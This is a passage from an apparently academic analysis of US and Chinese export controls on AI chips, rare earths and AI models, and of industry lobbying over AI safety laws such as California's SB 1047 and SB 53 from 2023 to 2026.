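An administration that issues such a rule can also withdraw it, as the Diffusion rule had shown. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the final text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times reports that the defence bill includes three export control measures that would limit the administration's freedom.

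**The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. The version Brian Mast first introduced in the House would have required officials to notify Congress of a sale and wait 30 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block it. Congress has rarely stopped an arms sale under a similar procedure, because the president can veto the resolution.

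The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first because officials already apply a presumption of denial to export licenses for Blackwell chips, which the January 2026 policy did not cover. The bill would stop Trump from changing that presumption in a trade deal, but only until about mid-2028 if the ban lasts the minimum period. Congress put no end date on the 1998 satellite rule, which lasted 15 years.

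The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to combat smuggling, and some chips would have to carry a means of reporting their location. Under one proposed method, a server at a known location would send a coded message to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Beijing. The method would give officials a routine check on resold chips, which the current rules lack.

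**The MATCH Act** would push the allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who favours strict controls, said negotiators had softened the bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The Netherlands and Japan could then have to choose between adopting an American restriction and having Washington impose it, as ASML and the Dutch government had to in 2023.

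McGuire said the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS had just imposed a similar rule, but a later administration would need Congress to undo a statutory requirement.

As of the latest reports, on 9 December 2026, the House had not voted on the final text but could do so that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill and Trump would have to sign it.

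### What the hearings revealed

The text appeared a week after Congress questioned Nvidia's leaders. American officials were also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China.

House members interviewed Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), and interviewed Teter the next day. Huang appeared at a public Senate hearing on 3 December.

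Teter's most important evidence concerned the licence conditions for the H200. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him draft security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed the draft to Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several government departments.

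The conditions were supposed to restrain the same customers who had to accept them. Teter said detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms. Regulators do often ask an industry whether a rule is workable, and conditions that no customer would accept would have stopped the sales altogether.

Evans reports that Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone. The House committee says he questioned whether it mattered if chips changed hands within China. He also said that Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers that it had decided to stop selling to companies in Alice Huang's network. If so, those companies could have ordered from the manufacturers instead.

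Republicans who support the chip bills selected the material in the committee's summary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied sharing sensitive information and said the company had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The hearings therefore revealed weak checks and very close contact with officials, but did not prove that the company had committed a crime.

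### Why 2026 went differently from 2025

Salience seems to explain the change neatly. In 2025 lawmakers settled the fate of the GAIN AI Act in closed negotiations that few voters followed, and Nvidia won. In 2026 the hearings put the company on the news every night, and Nvidia looked likely to lose. Culpepper would expect both results. The order of events makes the explanation less neat:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
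|---|---|
| July | Lawmakers move to put the three measures into the defence bill |
| September | Nvidia and AMD lobby the White House to remove or soften them |
| Late October | White House officials give congressional staff their views on the measures |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 3 December | Senator Tim Scott supports the bills and chairs the hearing with Huang |
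| 8 December | The final House text appears with all three measures |

The scandal did not produce the bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the effort to add them to the defence bill, four months before Huang resigned. Mast's committee had backed its version of AI Overwatch almost unanimously earlier in the year. The MATCH Act also has little to do with the scandal, since nobody has accused Dutch or Japanese toolmakers of sending chips through Megaspeed.

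The final negotiation decided the outcome in both years. Early drafting was necessary, because Congress could not have written three technical laws in a week, but it cannot explain why the two years differed. The GAIN AI Act had also reached the Senate's version of the defence bill months before it was dropped.

Scott's behaviour is the best evidence for salience. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he first signalled his support on 3 December, the day of the hearing. Questioning Huang on television while holding up the bills would have been awkward. Scott may have decided earlier and chosen that day for the announcement,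 but the scandal probably made refusing much harder.

The White House's position is the strongest rival explanation. The White House helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, describes Nvidia and AMD asking for similar help in September 2026. But The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reports that White House officials were discussing the measures with congressional staff by late October. If they were negotiating over the wording, the administration had already softened its opposition before the scandal. They could equally have been trying to weaken the bills until they no longer mattered. The 2026 result would be hard for Mastanduno's theory to explain only if Trump still firmly opposed the measures in December.

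The defence bill also gave Trump a reason to compromise. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president wanted the bill's military spending and money for the war with Iran, and would have to sign almost anything attached to it. That is a reason to expect the measures to become law once they are in the bill, but it does not explain how they got into it. The 2025 defence bill was almost as hard to veto, and the White House had the GAIN AI Act removed before the bill reached Trump.

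The midterm elections may have helped, mainly by changing expectations. The old Congress was still deciding in December, and its Republican chairmen led the effort. But with Democrats taking control in January, Nvidia and the White House could no longer expect to gain much by delay, and they may have preferred a softened bill from a Republican Congress to a stricter one a few months later. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows Senate Democrats already pressing Trump on export controls in September.

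Public attention therefore seems to have mattered most at the last step, when a finished bill needed one more senator. It helped Congress less with the H200. Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, and lawmakers of both parties objected, but BIS issued the rule anyway because it needed nobody else's consent. Attention also did not prevent concessions on the details. Negotiators had weakened the MATCH Act while the press was focused on Huang, and the ban on Blackwell sales had a minimum term of only 18 months.

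## How China controls its own technology and firms

China's leaders can restrict an export without having to win over a powerful legislator. China also makes technology that other countries want, which the Soviet Union mostly did not, so it is a better test than the Soviet Union of the claim that state-led economies control technology more easily.

### Laws and lists

The Export Control Law, China's main statute, took longer to pass than its American counterpart. The commerce ministry published a draft in June 2017, and the legislature passed the law in October 2020 after three readings. Before then, six regulations covered items such as nuclear goods, missiles and chemicals. The law requires licences for dual-use, military and nuclear items, including technical data and services. It also applies when a Chinese citizen or company passes a controlled item to a foreign organisation, much like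 the American rule on deemed exports. Fines can reach ten times the value of the illegal sales, and the government may retaliate against any country that "abuses" export controls against China.

China controls exports of know-how through a separate catalogue that dates from 2001. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and must register the contract to export any others. Chinese officials have used the catalogue tactically. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added recommendation algorithms like the one TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say over the sale.

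The ministry also lists foreign buyers, much as BIS does. In June 2026 it added ten American organisations, including drone makers and Oshkosh Defense, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The lawyers Jiang and Xiong describe a milder watch list for buyers when officials could not verify how they use dual-use goods. Sellers can still supply these buyers, but need an individual licence each time.

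Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim rules. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must first pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm. Research and internal tools are exempt. Hogue-Spears notes in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Baidu released its chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect and that 346 services had filed by April 2025. Baidu's quick release suggests that a prepared company could clear the assessment without much delay. The final rules were also looser than the April 2023 draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate.

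Military-civil fusion is supposed to work through shared laboratories, common standards and military contracts for private firms. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to run it. The need for a commission suggests that Chinese companies did not automatically do what the army needed. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 CNAS report that foreigners often mistake this ambition for something China has already achieved. The big state arms makers had little reason to share contracts with private newcomers, and secrecy rules kept many of those newcomers from learning what the military wanted.

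### Merger review and Nvidia's conditions

China's antitrust regulator can review a merger between two foreign companies if they sell enough in China. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion bid for the Dutch company NXP because China never approved it.

Nvidia needed the same approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that connects chips in a data centre. Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, told House members in his December interview that the company had accepted conditions in 2020 that neither side published. Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026).

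Teter said the regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer buy. Engineering work done in the United States is more likely to fall under American export law, so Beijing was using the merger approval to limit the future reach of American controls. Another version of the story, the Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), adds that the regulators had threatened to block the deal. The condition may have changed little, since Teter said Nvidia already planned to keep the operation in Israel.

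The regulator did publish other conditions, which required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American chip controls later made that partly impossible. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law, but gave few details. The case shows how Beijing could use a condition accepted in 2020 five years later.

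### Rare earths in 2025

Minerals gave Beijing more leverage than mergers did. It had been adding controls on them since 2023:

| Date | New control |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2023 | Licences for some graphite; ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
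| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad |

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

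On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Exports remained legal, but exporters had to apply for each sale and describe the foreign customer and the intended use, and officials had up to 45 working days to decide. Hardly anyone had a licence at first, so even harmless shipments stopped.

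Factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan. In early June the European parts makers' association said that officials had approved only about a quarter of its members' applications. Carmakers had no quick substitute for the magnets, as with Nexperia's chips.

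Washington retaliated, and in June the two sides made the deal that included the H20. Chinese magnet exports more than doubled between May and June, and by August they exceeded the previous year's level. The ministry could probably achieve this just by deciding to approve more applications, without new staff or rules.

On 9 October, soon after BIS issued its ownership rule, China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if the metals made up only 0.1 percent of a product's value. The second measure was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later the two presidents reached their truce, and before the main provisions of the October measures took effect, China suspended the measures for a year.

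On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to lapse, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* reports a similar extension, to 27 January, for gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States. The suspension never covered the licences of April 2025, which remain in force.

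The April control worked very well as a bargaining weapon. It closed foreign factories within two months and helped China regain access to the H20 chip. It is harder to say whether it denied the American military anything important, because an arms maker needs far less of these metals than a carmaker and can pay more for them. The control also gave customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. American chip companies had warned that their own government's controls would lead China to respond in the same way.

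### AI companies, their staff and their models

Chinese AI companies are mostly private. They were fairly free to sell shares to foreigners, send staff abroad and publish their models until Beijing restricted all three in 2026.

In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had Chinese founders but was by then a Singapore company. The order came after the deal had closed, so the founders had already moved their technology out of China and sold it. During 2026 officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

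The government restricted travel as well as deals. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long imposed similar limits on executives of state-owned enterprises. By September, officials were also telling the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get permission, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of a Bloomberg report.

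The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes new formal rules on outbound investment that have restricted sending technical staff abroad since July. Border rules that took effect on 15 September allow officials to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules and endangered industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). None of the competing democracies has a comparable power over its engineers. American deemed-export rules can restrict a foreigner's access to design files, but they don't allow officials to stop an American engineer from travelling abroad.

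Open-weight models were a harder problem for Beijing, because anyone can download and run them and they cannot then be recalled. In June and early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including open models and those not yet released. One person familiar with the meetings said officials also talked about making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

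The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was much milder than those discussions. It would add 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, says the prohibited items would include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents used in defence or core government work. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source releases would get simplified licensing, and the rules would not cover anything already public.

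A social media account linked to the state broadcaster gave the thresholds for restricted models, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports. A large model would fall under the rules if it met one of these conditions:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations;
- it had more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
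- its capability was among the top ten in the world.

Unlike the fixed thresholds that BIS set for chips, the capability condition sets a line that moves whenever a competitor improves, so a company cannot design a model to fall just below it. But somebody has to decide which ten models are best, and developers would have trouble predicting that decision before they finished training.

Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. Six days later, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open models and license them abroad. If that is right, Beijing cleared two of its best-known AI companies more than three weeks before the public consultation was due to end.

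### Companies that did not do as they were told

Beijing has often failed to make exporters follow its orders. Mineral smuggling is the best-documented example. The government's 2012 white paper on rare earths compared China's official exports with what foreign customs offices recorded as imports from China. The foreign figures were 35 to 59 percent higher in each year from 2006 to 2008. In 2011, when export quotas had pushed foreign prices far above domestic ones, the foreign total was more than twice the Chinese one, which means smugglers were exporting more than legal exporters were.

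Smuggling returned with the new controls. In May 2025 the government began a national campaign against it that covered gallium, germanium, antimony, tungsten and some rare earths. Reuters found in July that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, which mine little antimony, in the five months after China's ban. That was nearly as much as in the previous three years together. According to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*, the commerce ministry widened its system for reporting export control violations in 2026, and the system covers offences involving strategic minerals. The change suggests that the 2025 campaign had not solved the problem.

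Local governments were part of the reason smuggling lasted, since a mine that Beijing considered illegal still gave a poor county jobs and revenue. In 2011 the central government planned to bring most rare-earth mining in southern China under three large groups within two years. Provinces wanted their own companies to lead the mergers, and officials did not finish merging the industry into six state groups until about 2016. Many of the competing companies already belonged to some level of government, so private ownership was not the obstacle.

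State-owned companies have also sold weapons technology in ways that embarrassed the leadership. In 1995 a subsidiary of China's national nuclear company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory for roughly 70,000 dollars. The sale was a manager's decision, but it led to a long dispute with Washington, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

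*Chasing the Dragon*, a 2005 RAND study by Evan Medeiros, examined China's system for controlling sensitive exports. In the 1980s officials could control these exports by giving internal orders to a few state trading companies. Economic reform then created thousands of exporters who did not receive such orders, and Beijing gradually replaced the orders with published laws and control lists. Medeiros found the rules fairly good but weakly enforced. Officials were short of staff, many companies did not know the rules, and the government had announced very few penalties.

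Beijing may sometimes have tolerated sales it officially prohibited. Li Fangwei, a private trader also known as Karl Lee, supplied materials for Iran's missile programme for years. American prosecutors charged him in 2014, and China never handed him over. Outsiders cannot tell whether local officials protected him or the leadership found him useful. A secretive government can blame a company for a sale it wanted, so these cases are weaker evidence that China lost control of its firms than the smuggling figures, which the government published against its own interest.

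Recent AI policy has met resistance from much larger companies. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. Reuters had reported earlier that month that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted Nvidia's products despite official pressure. The two companies kept trying to get them in 2026, when they helped edit the American licence conditions for the H200. Few H200s reached China, so the government seems to have largely prevailed on direct purchases, but Chinese companies continued to use rented and smuggled chips.

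China has not approved any American AI model, but its researchers use them through foreign proxies. Officials implicitly tolerated this until they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). In September, InternetUA relayed a report that the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies meant to end China's reliance on American AI, had passed their own users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

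### Four meanings of "easier"

One government might control technology more easily than another because it adopts rules faster, faces less open opposition, enforces its rules better or loses less innovation as a result. China does better on some of these than on others.

China's advantage in speed is smaller than it looks. It imposed rare-earth licensing within two days of the American tariffs that prompted it, but an American president can act as quickly through BIS, which sent Nvidia its letter about the H20 that same month. China was slower to legislate. Its Export Control Law took more than three years, while the American act of 2018 took months. Beijing also allowed a month for public comment on its AI catalogue, whereas the H200 rule took effect the day BIS published it. China's main advantage is that a decision made at the top needs no later vote, so its rare-earth rules could not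 have been dropped from a defence bill, as a provision can be in Congress.

Open opposition is certainly weaker in China. No Chinese company has publicly attacked the AI catalogue, whereas Nvidia attacked the Diffusion rule on the day it appeared. But Chinese companies may still object in private. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), the political scientist Scott Kennedy found that companies there lobbied the central government regularly, and often directly instead of through trade associations. Alibaba and ByteDance attended the closed meetings of June and July 2026, and three months later the government published a draft that did not restrict most of their foreign business. The companies may have talked officials out of stricter limits, or officials may equally have decided for themselves that open models were too valuable to restrict, since Chinese open models now account for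 more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to an analyst whom MacCarthy cites.

Secrecy therefore biases the comparison between the United States and China. Suppose that each government considers ten controls and drops five after companies complain. An observer would count five defeats in Washington but none in Beijing, where only the five adopted controls would be public. Almost everything known about Nvidia's lobbying comes from American disclosure rules, journalists and testimony under oath, and even its private conditions with the Chinese regulator became public through Congress. China publishes no comparable record, so its companies probably have more influence than outsiders can see.

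China enforces its controls well when it deals with a few large companies. Officials know who runs Alibaba and can hold up that person's travel, funding or next product. Magnet exports also fell almost at once when China made licences compulsory. Enforcement is much weaker for goods that thousands of small traders can ship under false labels. Democracies show a similar pattern. The Dutch government has kept every EUV machine out of China because a single company makes them, while BIS struggles to trace servers that pass through several resellers. The number of sellers seems to matter more than the political system. However, China puts harsher pressure on individuals, which may make its largest firms more careful than their American counterparts.

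The harm to innovation is the hardest to measure, partly because the strictest rules for AI companies are only months old. Unlike Soviet enterprises, private Chinese firms have so far kept innovating, and Hogue-Spears notes that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored near the top on coding and agent tasks in July 2026. But the firms made much of that progress while they could still travel, raise foreign money and publish openly. State intervention in engineering decisions has sometimes slowed them down. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips in 2025, but repeated technical failures delayed the model, and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training.

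The travel rules may harm China even more. Talented engineers who expect to need permission for a family holiday once they become successful have a good reason to leave before then, and founders who saw what happened to Manus have a reason to start their companies abroad. Beijing can stop people from leaving once it has identified them as important, but students who might have founded the next DeepSeek can still leave because it has no good way to identify them.

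## AI firms and the fight over legislation, 2023 to 2026

China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. No American statute requires anything similar, although Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he was urging "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). By then lawmakers had begun to write duties for AI developers, with deadlines and fines.

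The first federal step was a set of promises that carried no penalties. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the start-up Inflection agreed with the Biden White House to test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the 16 companies on their public conduct, and the average was just over 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though a company might reasonably keep some of its security measures secret.

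In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share its safety test results. President Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office in January 2025. By then the main fight over AI legislation had moved to the states.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, on 29 September 2025.

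| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and 100 million dollars to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over 500 million dollars a year |
| Safety plan | Write one before training and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
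| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations | 1 million dollars per violation |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

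OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. Companies that publish open-weight models feared that they would be held liable for what others did with their models. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, made many of them, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but stopped just short of endorsing it.

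Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, so it could leave out a small model used for something dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which Lindblom would expect a governor to consider.

SB 53 met much less resistance, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Several trade groups still opposed the bill.

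The duties that survived were mostly ones that large developers had already accepted. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety plans. The rules that could have stopped a release, required an outside audit or imposed large fines on big companies all disappeared. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million, compared with a limit of $1 million under SB 53.

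Lobbying does not explain all of this. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 also does more than repeat old promises. Large developers still write their own plans, but the state can fine them for breaking the plans they publish, so a company can no longer quietly drop its precautions when a competitor does.

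New York also weakened its AI legislation, but did so within a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to 1 million and 3 million dollars. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

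### Overriding the states

In March 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan, Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow innovation, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

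Olson's theory would not predict such a lopsided defeat for a small group of rich companies. But the public did not have to organise against the ban, because governors and state attorneys general of both parties had objected to losing their powers. These officials played much the same role as the Pentagon's licensing staff play in disputes over chips.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again in December 2025 to pass it through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding from some states. A president cannot repeal a state law, but Fortune (2025) called the order another win for the industry.

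Later proposals offered the states' defenders more. A draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026).

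In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was drawn from a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would set one national standard and require more of larger developers, including incident reports and independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It would thus give companies the single set of rules they wanted, but it would also include audits, which California had dropped in 2025.

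Congress has passed none of these bills, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the 2026 elections, though a federal standard has become possible.

### Delay in Europe

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, a year after Altman had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. The act's requirements were to take effect in stages. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products would take effect in August 2028. The European Parliament and the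 member states agreed to the later dates in 2026.

The companies had a fair complaint, because the technical standards they needed for compliance were late. Europe postponed the rules that affected thousands of ordinary businesses but kept those for the few developers of the largest models, whose duties began on schedule in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Meta refused, and Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

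### The argument from competition with China

The companies' most effective argument in the United States was that regulation would help China. OpenAI, in its March 2025 comments, described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Senator Ted Cruz said that to win, the country had to out-innovate China and not burden developers with "European-style regulations."

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the origins of this thinking in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a proposed pause in AI development,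 "I don't think it's going to happen."

The study shows that senators and executives used similar language, but not that the senators got it from the executives. Leach quotes both Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, although Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third. Leach also chose the quotations without counting how common each theme was. He writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the study's own list has 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as industry.

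Abiri argues that weakening oversight to win the AI race makes a country less secure. The case for weakening it assumes that a faster country can keep its lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that the benefits of leading exceed the dangers of hasty deployment. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On one public leaderboard, where users compare answers from two models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If rivals catch up within months, Abiri argues, a country that gives up oversight gets a brief lead in exchange for lasting risks, including easier cyberattacks, wider access to biological weapons and, eventually, systems that nobody can control.

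This legal argument relies on other people's evidence, and it doesn't measure the delay any rule caused or the harm it prevented. Leaderboards also exaggerate how far China has caught up, because users struggle to tell two good answers apart. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months is a better figure, though it too suggests a short lead, and a short lead is easy to lose. If officials took two months to approve each new American model and Chinese developers faced no wait, a seven-month lead would shrink to five. That would matter a great deal if a few months could decide something important, such as who first finds the weaknesses in the other side's networks.

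### What the companies get right

Rivals beyond the law's reach are a real problem. Chinese developers face rules at home, but these mostly concern political content and services for the Chinese public. Anyone in California can download a Chinese open-weight model, and the state has little power over a developer that does no business there. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it even if DeepSeek had been based in California.

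The same example supports the complaint that lawmakers write rules too early. Regulators chose 10²⁶ operations because training computation was a convenient sign of a model's capability, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. BIS made a similar mistake when it set its chip limits before inference became so important, though it can correct such a number faster than a legislature can.

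Compliance costs are a weaker argument against regulation for the biggest developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a threshold based on computing power covers only a few companies, which train models above it once or twice a year, and that complying would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power, and accepts that the proposal makes much less sense if they don't. Costs could grow if many states wrote different rules. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, though most had nothing to do with the largest models. A company can meet both the California and New York reporting deadlines by following the stricter one.

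All of these arguments are stronger against rules that require permission before a release than against rules that require disclosure. SB 53 makes a developer publish a report when it releases a model, which barely delays the release. The argument about China therefore gives little reason to oppose SB 53, though companies and their allies used it against every kind of state regulation.

### Developers against chipmakers, and against each other

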